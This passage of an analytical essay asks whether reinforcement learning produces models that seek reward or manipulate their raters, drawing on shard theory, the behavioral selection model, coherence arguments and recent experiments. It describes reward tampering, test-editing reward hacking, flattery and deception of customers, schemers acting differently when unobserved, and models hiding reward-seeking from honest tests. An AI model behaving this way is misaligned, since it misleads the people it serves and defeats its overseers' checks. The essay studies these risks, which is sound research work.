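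Reviewing the essay on the forum where it appeared, Olli Järviniemi defended its basic point that the claim that models maximise reward needs an argument, because it isn't true by definition. But he also thought that "trained models get high reward" was a good first approximation, and later added that various forms of reward-seeking were very likely. Other replies go further and dispute how much a model's starting point matters at all, citing the pressure that longer and stronger training exerts.

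### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope developed these ideas into *shard theory*, an account of how values form in people and in trained networks. A shard is an influence on decisions that is learned through past reinforcement and is active only in some contexts.

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, where Turner then worked, uses friendship as an example. Seeing a friend smile triggers a reward in the brain. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke or to spend time with the friend. Many such events build a friendship shard, which influences a person's choices when friends are around or come to mind but has little effect when the person is filling in a tax return. LessWrong's *shard theory* page applies the same definition to artificial networks. When a shard's activity leads to reinforcement, the circuits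 behind it grow stronger, and the shard becomes more likely to activate on similar inputs.

On this theory, a value is an influence on which plans the agent chooses, not a score it tries to maximise. In a later essay on his site, Turner explains "I value doing well at school" as an influence that, in a range of contexts, favours plans leading to learning, good grades and honour among classmates. Such an influence can be imperfect without being dangerous, because the agent doesn't search for strange plans that would satisfy it in unintended ways.

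The shop's assistant might have one shard that favours describing products accurately and another that favours agreeing with a confident customer. A neutral question about the boots would mostly activate the first, but "These are waterproof, right? I've already told my wife they are" might activate the second. A developer who expected shards would want to know which situations had strengthened each one. They would also test the assistant with questions that activate both, because its average honesty over all conversations could hide the problem.

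Pope, interviewed on the AI safety podcast AXRP, divides human values into a tendency for certain plans to come to mind and a preference among the plans that do. People thinking about how to get someone's mother out of a burning building imagine firefighters rescuing her. They don't think of blowing up the building, although that would also get her out. In the two-reply example, p is small if false answers rarely come up as options for the assistant.

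In the same interview, Pope argues for copying the process that gives people their values instead of specifying the values one by one. He compares this to having a second painter copy a painting. A photograph would reproduce the colours more exactly but miss the texture of the brushwork and the smell of the paint, whereas the painter may reproduce features that nobody thought to list. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, replies that a camera gives finer control over whatever can be measured. That control is useful for claims about waterproof boots, which a developer can check and reward directly. It helps less with an assistant that exploits a customer's loneliness, since few developers could list in advance every form this might take.

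Shard theory still makes only loose predictions. Its definition of a shard doesn't specify which parts of a network belong to which shard, so any inconsistency is easy to explain afterwards by supposing that another shard was active. The theory also assumes that separate influences persist, whereas some critics expect a capable model to make its values consistent. Turner later became less attached to forecasting which shards would form. He had come to expect that the most important AIs would be language models equipped with tools, and that the models would not themselves be agents.

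### What this means for incentive analysis

The definition of an instrumental control incentive begins "for all optimal policies", and a trained network is generally not an optimal policy. Everitt and colleagues nevertheless offer their diagrams as a way to understand and predict how trained systems behave. Farquhar and colleagues see an advantage in defining intentional influence in a way that is "agnostic to the specific implementation of the agent", including its model and algorithm. If Turner is right that these details help determine which policy training reaches, ignoring them is a serious weakness when predicting what a trained system will do.

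The two replies show how the prediction can fail in both directions. Suppose the manipulative reply earns its extra 0.4 by changing what the customer believes. The only optimal policy manipulates every time, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the customer's beliefs. But an assistant that starts with a 1 in 100 million chance of giving the manipulative reply will still almost never manipulate anyone after millions of training steps.

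Now suppose the designer cuts the path through the customer's beliefs and the two replies earn the same. This removes the incentive to manipulate but creates no incentive not to, because every value of p now achieves the maximum. Manipulating 70% of the time is therefore an optimal policy, and the theorem holds for it.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention from instrumental control incentives. Intention concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, while an instrumental control incentive concerns what optimal policies would gain or lose through a variable. Still, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility. If the utility is the redesigned reward, an assistant that keeps misleading customers out of habit doesn't intend to mislead them, though the customers are still harmed. Turner disputes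 whether the training reward should be treated as the agent's utility.

Turner tells researchers to stop worrying about finding "outer objectives", the ones a designer writes down, that are "safe to maximize", because he doesn't expect training to produce anything that maximises them. He would rather ask how to grow good cognition inside the model.

His premises don't fully support this advice. A developer could reject every claim about optimal policies and still use Farquhar and colleagues' scores, because the scores don't reinforce replies for changing a customer's preferences. His premises do undermine the hope that a well-designed objective is enough by itself.

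### What Turner has revised

In the 2022 essay, Turner asks why the rubbish robot wouldn't think "putting this away will lead to reward" early in training, and have training strengthen that thought. He answers that a robot working in a blue room could equally think "putting this away will lead to the wall being blue", yet nobody expects it to become obsessed with blue walls.

In 2025 he added a note to the copy of the essay on his website, TurnTrout, admitting that he hadn't understood what pretraining would do. Before RL begins, a language model has already been trained on text about reward and about AIs that chase it. It may therefore generate thoughts about reward early on, and RL from human feedback "may well reinforce such thoughts". He adds that the question is still empirical.

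This weakens his case for assistants. The training data for the shop's base model probably included claims that customers reward confidence and that chatbots trained on ratings learn to flatter. The idea of seeking a thumbs-up may therefore come up from the start of RL, often enough for training to reinforce it easily.

In a follow-up, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), Turner gives further reasons why he now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022. Models may imitate the stereotype of a reward-seeking AI found in their training data. He also thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to. But he still predicts that ordinary RL won't produce a reward optimiser spontaneously.

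His main evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an Anthropic experiment that trained a model on a series of tasks meant to lead it towards tampering with its own reward. The model modified the reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials, which is rare but far more frequent than 1 in 100 million. With the rewards in the two-reply example, a behaviour that starts at this rate would need about 10,000/η steps to reach 50%. A low rate before the behaviour is rewarded in training therefore gives only limited reassurance about the rate afterwards.

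The follow-up also separates reward optimisation from *specification gaming*, in which a model finds an unintended way to produce high-scoring outputs, such as writing code that contains the expected test answers instead of computing them. Turner agrees that models often do this and thinks it is nearly all of the observed behaviour that people call "reward hacking". *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) also distinguishes behaviour that RL reinforced because the reward was badly specified from cheating on a task set out in the model's instructions.

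The false answer about the boots is most naturally explained as a bad habit that a badly specified reward reinforced. It could also be reward optimisation, if the assistant lied in order to get the rating. Under Turner's test for a reward optimiser, deceiving the process that assigns the reward counts as tampering with the reward, and here the customer assigns it. The reply would be the same in both cases. Turner points out that even written reasoning that mentions reward wouldn't settle the question, because "reward" might be loose language for doing well, or a phrase copied from the training text. Experiments that reinforce different reasoning behind the same behaviour get closer to an answer.

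In a 2023 note, Turner also limits the essay's argument to *model-free* policy gradient methods, which learn from the rewards of actions already tried and don't use a model of the world to plan ahead. The usual methods for training assistants on human feedback belong to this family. Turner expected to reach similar conclusions about many systems that do plan, but not all of them. AIXI, a theoretical agent that searches over possible futures for the one with the most reward, would maximise reward by construction. He suspects that the key factor is how much of its computation a system uses for search while it runs. If an assistant drafted many replies and sent whichever one a reward model scored highest, it could send a manipulative reply even if such replies were very rare and training had not made them more common.

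## Does stronger training push a model towards whatever earns most?

According to the *optimisation-pressure reply*, training keeps strengthening whatever behaviour earns reward, even if Turner is right that a trained model doesn't have reward as its goal. Longer training also leaves fewer such behaviours undiscovered.

The reply also applies to developers. Researchers who design RL methods try to build systems that score highly across many domains at a reasonable cost. One run may not explore enough to satisfy the convergence theorems, but if it stalls at a low reward, its developers lengthen it, make the model try a wider range of answers, or switch to a better algorithm, and they keep adjusting until the reward rises. The shop would add similar pressure if it trained ten versions of its assistant and launched the one with the most thumbs-ups. Even if training had barely increased flattery,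 that choice could favour the most flattering version.

But developers can only correct a shortfall they can see. A coding model that passes 60% of its tests has room to improve. Nobody knows the highest thumbs-up rate an assistant could reach, so developers wouldn't notice if the assistant failed to discover a manipulative scheme lasting 20 conversations. Developers also care about more than the reward, as OpenAI showed when it withdrew the flattering update to GPT-4o. The reply is therefore most convincing for manipulation that a model can easily find and that doesn't alarm anyone.

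### Which patterns gain influence

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) turn this reasoning into a method of prediction in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They think of a model as a collection of *cognitive patterns*, computations that affect what it does. A pattern can be as narrow as "if there is rubbish in view, grab it". It can also be a *motivation*, which favours whatever actions seem likely to lead to some outcome. A pattern's *influence* is how much the model's actions across many situations would change without it.

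The method has four steps:

1. Draw a causal graph of training that starts with the model's actions and ends with a pattern having influence once the model is in use. In their example, a coding model earns reward for passing tests and for pleasing a reward model, and RL then strengthens the patterns responsible for the reward.
2. Choose a candidate pattern and work out which actions it would favour.
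3. Follow the arrows to see how much those actions would increase the pattern's own later influence. This is the pattern's *fitness*.
4. Combine the fitness with a prior, which reflects how likely the pattern was for other reasons, such as what the model learned in pretraining.

Training can strongly favour a pattern that doesn't aim at reward. Suppose the shop's assistant aims to raise the customer satisfaction figure on a manager's dashboard. The dashboard plays no part in training, but thumbs-ups raise both the figure and the reward, so training strengthens the pattern. Training stops strengthening it if the assistant learns to edit the dashboard directly, because editing earns no reward. Mallen and Shlegeris make the same point about a model that aims to raise the reward number in its log files.

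### Three kinds of motive that earn the most

In their basic graph, three kinds of motive have the highest possible fitness.

*Fitness-seekers* pursue influence over the deployed model's behaviour, or a close cause of that influence, such as reward. For example, the shop's assistant might pursue thumbs-ups for their own sake.

*Schemers* pursue something that this influence would make possible. The assistant might want one brand of boots to dominate the market in ten years, and collect thumbs-ups so that the shop keeps using the assistant.

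*Optimal kludges* are mixtures of narrower drives that together earn the maximum reward. For example, the assistant might like describing products, tend to agree with confident customers, and have a habit of calling boots waterproof.

The fitness-seeker, the schemer and the kludge would all tell the customer that the leaky boots are waterproof, because that answer gets the best ratings. They may behave differently once the shop removes the thumbs-up button. The schemer could start steering customers towards its favourite brand whenever nobody is checking, while the kludge would probably keep its old habits. The fitness-seeker is harder to predict, but it might act as though its answers could still affect training. According to a follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), the main reason to ask about motives is that models that behave the same way in training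 can behave very differently afterwards.

The shop intended the assistant to be motivated by helping the customer, which isn't one of the three motives. An assistant with that motive loses some thumbs-ups by giving the honest answer. Mallen and Shlegeris think this loss makes the intended motive less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Their model supports part of each account. If manipulation earns more, every motive with maximum fitness will manipulate during training, as the objective-centred account predicts. But the reward gives no basis for selecting among motives that earn the same amount. The trained model's starting point and history partly determine which of these motives it ends up with and how close it gets to maximum fitness, as the disposition-centred account holds.

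### Why varied training favours general motives

A kludge needs a suitable drive for every situation. Suppose the shop starts selling tents. A habit of calling boots waterproof doesn't help the assistant answer questions about tents, but a general motive to say whatever the customer will rate highly can lead it to call the tents waterproof too. If customers reward that answer, training strengthens the general motive, and the same can happen with each new product.

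We can extend the two-reply calculation from the previous section to show how much variety matters. Suppose each training step uses one conversation, the learning rate is η, and the misleading answer always earns 0.4 more than the honest one. For each kind of product, the assistant has a separate habit of misleading customers, which starts at 1% and grows only through conversations about that product. The general motive starts at 1 in 10,000, but every conversation strengthens it.

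| Kinds of product | Steps until each narrow habit reaches 50% | Steps until the general motive reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 2,700/η | about 25,000/η |
| 100 | about 27,000/η | about 25,000/η |
| 1,000 | about 270,000/η | about 25,000/η |

The general motive develops faster once the shop sells more than about 93 kinds of product. If the general motive started at 1 in 100,000, the threshold would be about 925. This sketch assumes that the general motive carries over perfectly between products, that the narrow habits don't carry over at all, and that neither affects the other's growth.

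Mallen and Shlegeris compare the process to language models learning general rules of text instead of memorising documents. One reader replied that larger models also memorise a growing share of their training documents, so general patterns don't necessarily displace narrow ones. Mallen and Shlegeris also say that training may not use a wide enough variety of reward functions. If developers use only a handful, one drive for each might be enough. The shop could add a thousand products and still have only one thumbs-up button, and "make the customer feel good" might then earn nearly all the available reward.

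### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* (2026) explores the effect of variety with a mathematical model. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. On each task,

expected reward = p × R + (1 − p) × L,

where p is the chance that the model reasons about reward, R is its average reward when it does, and L is its average reward when it doesn't. At first p is very small.

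During training, p rises if R is greater than L. R and L also improve with practice, each faster the more often the model uses the corresponding approach. Both can eventually reach the maximum, so a model could in principle perform perfectly without ever thinking about reward. Progress on one task partly carries over to others.

With a single task, reward-seeking can take over in two ways. It may earn more from the start, provided the other approach doesn't catch up too quickly. Or it may earn the same at first, then improve fast enough to earn more.

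Adding tasks changed the result in one set of calculations, where the tendency to reason about reward carried over well between tasks and task-specific skills hardly carried over. Reward-seeking took over once the number of tasks passed a threshold. The threshold rose as the initial p fell, roughly in a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. So in this model, making reward-seeking rarer at the start can stop it from taking over with a given number of tasks but fail with a larger number. Simulations with tasks that differed from one another gave a similar pattern, as long as reward-seeking had an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as the other skills.

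These results come from equations, without experiments on language models. The equations assume that getting better at a task directly doesn't improve the attempts that involve reasoning about reward, which the post describes as probably unrealistic. They also assume much of the conclusion, namely that reward-seeking is the approach that generalises. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well and isn't reward-seeking. Similarly, reading product specifications carefully would help the shop's assistant with boots, tents and stoves, so variety in training could strengthen that skill instead if it earned as much reward as pleasing customers. The post proposes testing the equations on small language models in which researchers can measure each quantity.

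Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* places more emphasis on where training starts. In its toy model, the strategies an AI happens to explore first can determine which solution it learns, a "rich-get-richer" effect.

### What holds the pressure back

Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect powerful models to reach maximum fitness. They think many current models probably finish RL without learning certain ways to cheat that would have earned reward, because the models never tried them. Such models stay closer to how they were after pretraining.

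Early experience can have the same effect. A model that tries a crude form of cheating, gets caught a few times and stops may never discover a subtler version that would have earned more reward. Mallen and Shlegeris find this path dependence somewhat plausible and concede that, if it is common, their theoretical model won't be much help in predicting motives.

The priors favour different motives. One general motive may take fewer parameters to represent than many separate drives, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. Narrow habits are quicker to act on, which favours kludges. Training on documents that describe the intended character can make that character more likely from the start. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, cautions that such training becomes less effective as the amount of RL grows, because RL can gradually remove whatever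 lowers the reward.

In an *honest test*, developers truthfully offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A pure reward-seeker takes the offer, even if the developers will then retrain it before release. If developers run such tests and act on the results, reward-seeking is no longer the disposition most likely to survive to release. The shop could run a simpler test by comparing the assistant's claims with the shop's own records of returned boots, provided it kept those records out of training.

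Testing can also favour motives that are harder to detect. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) distinguishes reward-seekers from *deployment influence-seekers*, which give up reward when that helps them stay in use. An influence-seeker would refuse the offer in an honest test because accepting would expose it. Developers who keep training against whatever their tests reveal may end up with an influence-seeker, or with a reward-seeker that no longer believes the offers.

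The behavioural selection model also leaves out what happens when a capable AI reflects on its own motives. According to the follow-up post, this reflection might be the dominant influence on those motives.

### Evidence from real training runs

Some evidence suggests that RL makes models pay more attention to how they are graded. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, reasoned more and more about grading and oversight over part of its RL training for capabilities. This happened in games as well as in tests of ability and alignment. But a model can think about its grader without cheating it, and successful reward hacking stayed very rare over the same stretch of training, according to a reply quoted in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critical essay on the study.

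*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's beliefs about the grader change what it does. This is usually hard to tell, because a reward-seeker and a model that follows its developers' wishes act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on invented memos, articles and style guides. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite, and the other copy's documents swapped the two. If both copies do what they believe the grader rewards, they will behave differently from each other.

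They first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it mostly identified the right party. Then they applied it to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, before any safety training. Some of the documents were about trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. As training went on, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. o3's behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks and mixed on the other two.

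Another experiment set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then break the promise to complete its work. It did so at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. RL had made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed about the grader, so the late checkpoint would have looked better on a test that seemed to reward honesty.

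The researchers also examined two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. In gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style was 86 percentage points after this training, compared with 33 in the original model. In Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original.

This is good evidence that RL can increase reward-seeking, though the trend over training comes from a single run and most of the tasks were short coding problems. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking more broadly than Turner defines a reward optimiser. They count a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. Breaking a promise to finish a task doesn't show that o3 would prefer reward without the task, so Turner's narrower prediction could still be right.

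### Pleasing the rater or helping the customer

In most of the shop's conversations, these two motives lead to the same answer. For example, a correct answer pleases a customer who wants brown boots in a particular size. Suppose the motives lead to different answers in only 5% of conversations, and pleasing the rater earns 0.4 more in each of those. The motive to please the rater then has an average advantage of 0.02. Starting from 1%, it still reaches 50%, but it needs about 5,400/η steps, compared with 270/η if the motives conflicted every time.

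Pleasing the rater has a larger advantage over answering honestly when the assistant understands customers better than products. If new boots arrive every week with poor descriptions, the assistant often can't give a useful answer, but it can always tell what the customer hopes to hear. Better product information would reduce this advantage by making honest answers more useful, even if the shop kept the same thumbs-up button.

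The outcome also depends on what customers can check. Redwood Research describes fitness-seekers as models that try to perform well only in ways that someone can verify, and argues that current models increasingly resemble them. An assistant like this would be accurate about the colour and the price, which the customer can see on the screen, and unreliable about leaks. Asking for ratings a month later would reward honesty about leaks, but it wouldn't necessarily turn a rater-pleaser into a helper, because both motives would then lead to the honest answer and the same ratings.

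The assistant might also keep the motive of helping customers but learn something false about what they want. Redwood Research lists the possibility of a model that thinks of itself as helpful but that training has convinced that users want whatever earns reward. The shop's assistant might come to believe that customers asking about waterproofing mainly want reassurance. Telling it that they want the truth could correct the mistake. But a rater-pleaser might also become honest if it took this as a hint about future ratings. To tell the two apart, the shop would have to convince the assistant that customers want the truth but still give higher ratings to reassurance. The mistaken helper should then admit that the boots leak, while the rater-pleaser should keep calling them waterproof.

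## Would a capable model make its values consistent, and would that bring manipulation back?

Training may leave an assistant with a mixture of drives, none of which is a plan to manipulate anyone. But a capable model could detect that its drives conflict and resolve the conflict by adopting one consistent ranking of outcomes. This is the *coherence reply* to the disposition-centred account. If the model then pursued the top-ranked outcome by any means that worked, it would behave much like the optimal policies of incentive analysis and manipulate people whenever that helped.

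### Paying to go in a circle

Suppose the shop's assistant has three possible replies to the question about the leaky boots. The frank reply is that they leak in steady rain, the evasive one is that hikers love them, and the false one is that they are fully waterproof. Each comparison brings out a different drive:

- It prefers the frank reply to the false one, because it dislikes lying.
- It prefers the false reply to the evasive one, because it likes to give a clear answer.
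- It prefers the evasive reply to the frank one, because it dislikes disappointing customers.

The assistant also has 100 credits for looking up product information, and it prefers more credits to fewer. It starts with the evasive draft and can spend one credit to swap its current draft for another. It swaps the evasive draft for the false one, the false one for the frank one, and the frank one for the evasive one. It now has the draft it started with but only 97 credits, so it is worse off by its own standards.

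Philosophers call this a *money pump*. Nobody has to be exploiting the assistant, since one that kept redrafting its replies would waste effort in the same way. If the assistant can see this, it has a reason to reverse one of the three preferences. Any of them will do:

| Preference it reverses | Resulting ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Evasive over frank | Frank, false, evasive |
| Frank over false | False, evasive, frank |
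| False over evasive | Evasive, frank, false |

### Does all behaviour count as consistent?

Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), argues that consistency by itself tells us nothing about what an agent will do. Take any policy and define a utility function over histories h and actions a:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

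The policy gets the highest possible utility at every step, so it maximises U. A robot that only twitches maximises a function like this, and so does the assistant with 97 credits, if it wanted exactly that series of swaps.

The usual worries about powerful AI, for example that it would gather resources or resist changes to its goals, concern agents that are goal-directed in the ordinary sense. Shah argues that we can't infer such goals from an agent's intelligence alone. He agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot, but that is a fact about what people build, and it needs its own argument. He also expects that an agent with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed.

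Grace (2021) replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that an agent's consistency depends on what it actually prefers, as well as on whether some utility function fits its behaviour. She imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for morning classes, then takes $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than $5 would have bought. Someone could invent a utility function that favours this sequence, but if the assistant wants the user to have a good membership and keep their money, it has a reason to change, and its developers have a reason to change it.

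Grace also thinks that Shah shows only what is possible, while the question is what becomes more likely. An agent that repairs its preferences will probably end up with similar preferences that conflict less. If it began by caring about money and clicks, it will probably keep caring about them rather than come to want a particular series of twitches. It will probably also waste less effort, which would make it more goal-directed.

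She doesn't know how strong this pressure is, and notes that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. The argument may not even apply to a system that has behavioral tendencies but nothing like preferences. An assistant that flatters customers purely out of habit might be such a system.

### Preferences with gaps

Writers on AI risk often cite "coherence theorems", which are supposed to show that an agent will choose badly by its own standards in some situation unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility (the average utility of possible outcomes, weighted by probability). Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no such theorem exists.

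The best-known candidate is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. It proves that we can represent an agent this way if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it still does when each is mixed with the same chance of Z.
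- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

The theorem does not show that an agent that violates its axioms will suffer losses or be exploited. Money-pump arguments are meant to show this, but they rest on further assumptions, and Thornley doubts the ones used to defend completeness.

An agent without complete preferences has a *preferential gap*. Suppose it can't rank a Fabergé egg against a wedding album. If it were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg and the dollar, but with a gap it still has no preference. The agent might therefore trade the egg and a dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, and lose a dollar without ever acting against a preference.

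Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up the egg and the dollar therefore keeps the album. He shows that this rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. By following the rule, such an agent can keep the gaps in its preferences and avoid the loss.

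The rule doesn't help the assistant in the three-drafts example, because that assistant's strict preferences go in a circle. It would help an assistant that has no ranking between honesty and tact in some cases. But the rule requires memory, so an assistant that starts every conversation afresh couldn't apply it across conversations.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has a stronger money pump, which assumes that only the options an agent can still reach affect whether its choice is rational. Thornley answers that a prediction about AI must instead assume that advanced systems will in fact ignore options they turned down earlier, which they have a good reason not to do.

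Readers of the post objected that completeness seems reasonable, and asked for an example of a capable, useful system without it. They also pointed out that a powerful AI might violate the axioms only in some trivial situation that never comes up. Thornley replied that he was denying a narrower claim, that every agent whose choices don't fit expected utility theory will choose badly in at least one situation. He seems right to deny it, but the readers' second point matters more for manipulation, because an assistant could have many gaps in its preferences and still pursue approval consistently in nearly every conversation.

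### What happens when a model reflects?

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, uses reflection to argue against shard theory. He criticizes Turner's proposal to train an AI to care about diamonds by rewarding it for getting them. Soares expects problems well before the AI reflects on its values. He thinks an AI trained only to get diamonds won't learn to think well, and the harder tasks that would teach it to think will also strengthen other drives, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Even the diamond drive may actually be a drive for glitter, or for being near diamonds.

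Reflection makes the AI's eventual values harder to predict, because they depend heavily on how it resolves conflicts among its current ones. People who could never kill a hundred thousand others one by one can still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this inconsistency might conclude that distant people matter as much as those nearby, or that nearby people matter less than previously thought. Soares adds that the strongest feeling doesn't always win. Someone who loves mocking opponents but feels slightly uneasy about it may, on reflection, side with the unease.

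Shard theorists answer that an agent's present values guide its reflection. In his AXRP interview, Pope describes people as judging some of their learned preferences by others, so they want to keep some traits and don't mind losing others. For example, someone who wants to remain a good person but doesn't care about staying better at Python than at JavaScript would happily take a pill that improved their JavaScript, but not one that made them cruel.

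*Contra "Strong Coherence"* adds that becoming sensible doesn't require a single utility function. An agent that cares about dogs and diamonds can learn not to waste resources that would get it more of either, without applying one formula in every context.

This answer explains how honesty could survive reflection, but not why it would. The assistant's present values also include pleasing customers, and that value might influence reflection in its own favour just as much. Shard theory implies that the active values depend on context, and reflection is a context too. An assistant might be honest whenever a customer asks about boots, yet draw on different drives when it thinks about what it values. Character training that includes written self-reflection, as Maiya and colleagues' method does, may therefore matter more than its share of the training data would suggest.

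### How consistent are language models now?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each question in both orders, then checked random sets of three outcomes for circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The largest models had circular preferences in less than 1% of these sets, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips.

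The largest models also gave their highest-ranked answer more than 60% of the time when replying freely to questions such as which painting to save from a museum fire. Larger models were more opposed to futures in which their strongest preferences had flipped, although Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that models actively resist such changes.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies a stricter test. Suppose a model picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. If its choices came from one ranking plus the same kind of random noise on every option, it would pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Every combination of model and dataset in the study showed significant violations of this rule.

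These results are consistent with the low rate of circles, because a model can break the stricter rule and still rank A above B above C on average. Mazeika and colleagues' statistical model also lets some outcomes be noisier than others, which can produce violations even with a single ranking. So the study rules out a single ranking with uniform noise, but not every kind of single ranking.

The alternative is that a model switches between several rankings, each consistent in itself, and uses one of them for each choice. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) sets out the mathematics of this possibility. An assistant that used the three repaired rankings equally often would pick frank over false, false over evasive and evasive over frank, each two-thirds of the time. Its preferences would look circular, although none of the rankings is. If the situation determined which ranking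 applied, its behaviour would be close to what shard theory predicts.

How much the situation matters varies between models. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compares how 30 models trade off short-term against long-term rewards. Reframing the scenario shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points and barely changed others'.

Most of this evidence comes from asking models what they prefer. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) instead had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models again had fewer circular preferences, though several models strongly favoured whichever option appeared in a particular position.

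The models also avoided questions whose honest answer the person asking probably wouldn't welcome, a pattern Wang and colleagues call *covert sycophancy*. The effect was 310 points on the Elo scale, which means that a model choosing between two otherwise similar questions would pick the one with the unwelcome answer about 14% of the time. Avoiding a question isn't the same as answering it falsely, and the shop's assistant can't usually choose its customers. But the finding shows that a preference can be consistent across models and still be one that developers wouldn't want.

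A model's consistent ranking of outcomes may also fail to motivate it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings to seven models' choices, and the rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other AI models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Zhou and Ackerman also varied the instructions in other ways to check that the models could write better or worse when prompted to.

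| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to do well against not urged | 76.8% |
| Told it was "world-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance. A model may consistently say it prefers one outcome but make no extra effort to bring it about, at least in writing tasks like these.

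None of these experiments showed a model noticing a conflict between its drives and resolving it. More capable models may give more consistent answers because of what they learned in pretraining. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is also why different models' rankings grow more alike. The trend toward consistency is evidence that future models will have consistent preferences, but weaker evidence that they will pursue a single goal.

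### Which drive wins?

Even a model that made its values consistent could end up with any of the three repaired rankings. Bales argues similarly in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* that, for AI in general, the formal model of how an AI decides sometimes matters less than which goals, if any, the AI is likely to develop.

Suppose the assistant gives up its weakest preference, measured by how many credits it would pay to act on it. Say it would pay 5 for a frank reply over a false one, 3 for an evasive reply over a frank one, and 2 for a false reply over an evasive one. It gives up the last of these and ranks the evasive reply first. It would have ranked the frank reply first if character training had cut its dislike of disappointing customers from 3 to 1, or the false reply first if thumbs-up training had cut its dislike of lying from 5 to 1. And if Soares is right that the weaker drive sometimes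 prevails, we couldn't reliably predict the outcome even from these numbers.

In the objective-centred account, consistency leads to manipulation only on the further assumption that the model will settle on a goal about results, such as satisfied customers, and rank it above any objection to deceiving them. If it did, consistency would make the manipulation more skilful. The assistant would stop flattering customers who see through flattery, and would save its false claims for things customers can't check.

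Redesigning the reward might also come too late. A path-specific objective doesn't reward the assistant for changing what customers believe. But if the assistant already has the goal of satisfying customers, and false beliefs satisfy them, that goal gives it the instrumental control incentive that the designer removed from the reward.

The disposition-centred account requires honesty to be well established before the model starts to reflect on its values, and to influence that reflection. Honesty must also limit the model's own actions, because an assistant that only wanted customers to hold as many true beliefs as possible might exaggerate one of a product's faults to frighten a careless customer into reading the full specifications.

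As Shah's construction shows, a utility function can cover actions as well as results. An assistant that ranks every deceptive reply below every honest one, whatever the consequences, is consistent, so no money pump gives it a reason to change. Becoming more consistent could even make such an assistant less manipulative. If it was honest about boots but tended to agree with confident customers, it might notice the discrepancy and start correcting those customers too.

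## How is a disposition against manipulation trained?

To establish honesty early, developers write down how the model should behave and turn that description into training text. The text may contain sample answers, explanations of why honesty matters, or stories about an AI that behaves well.

### What developers ask for

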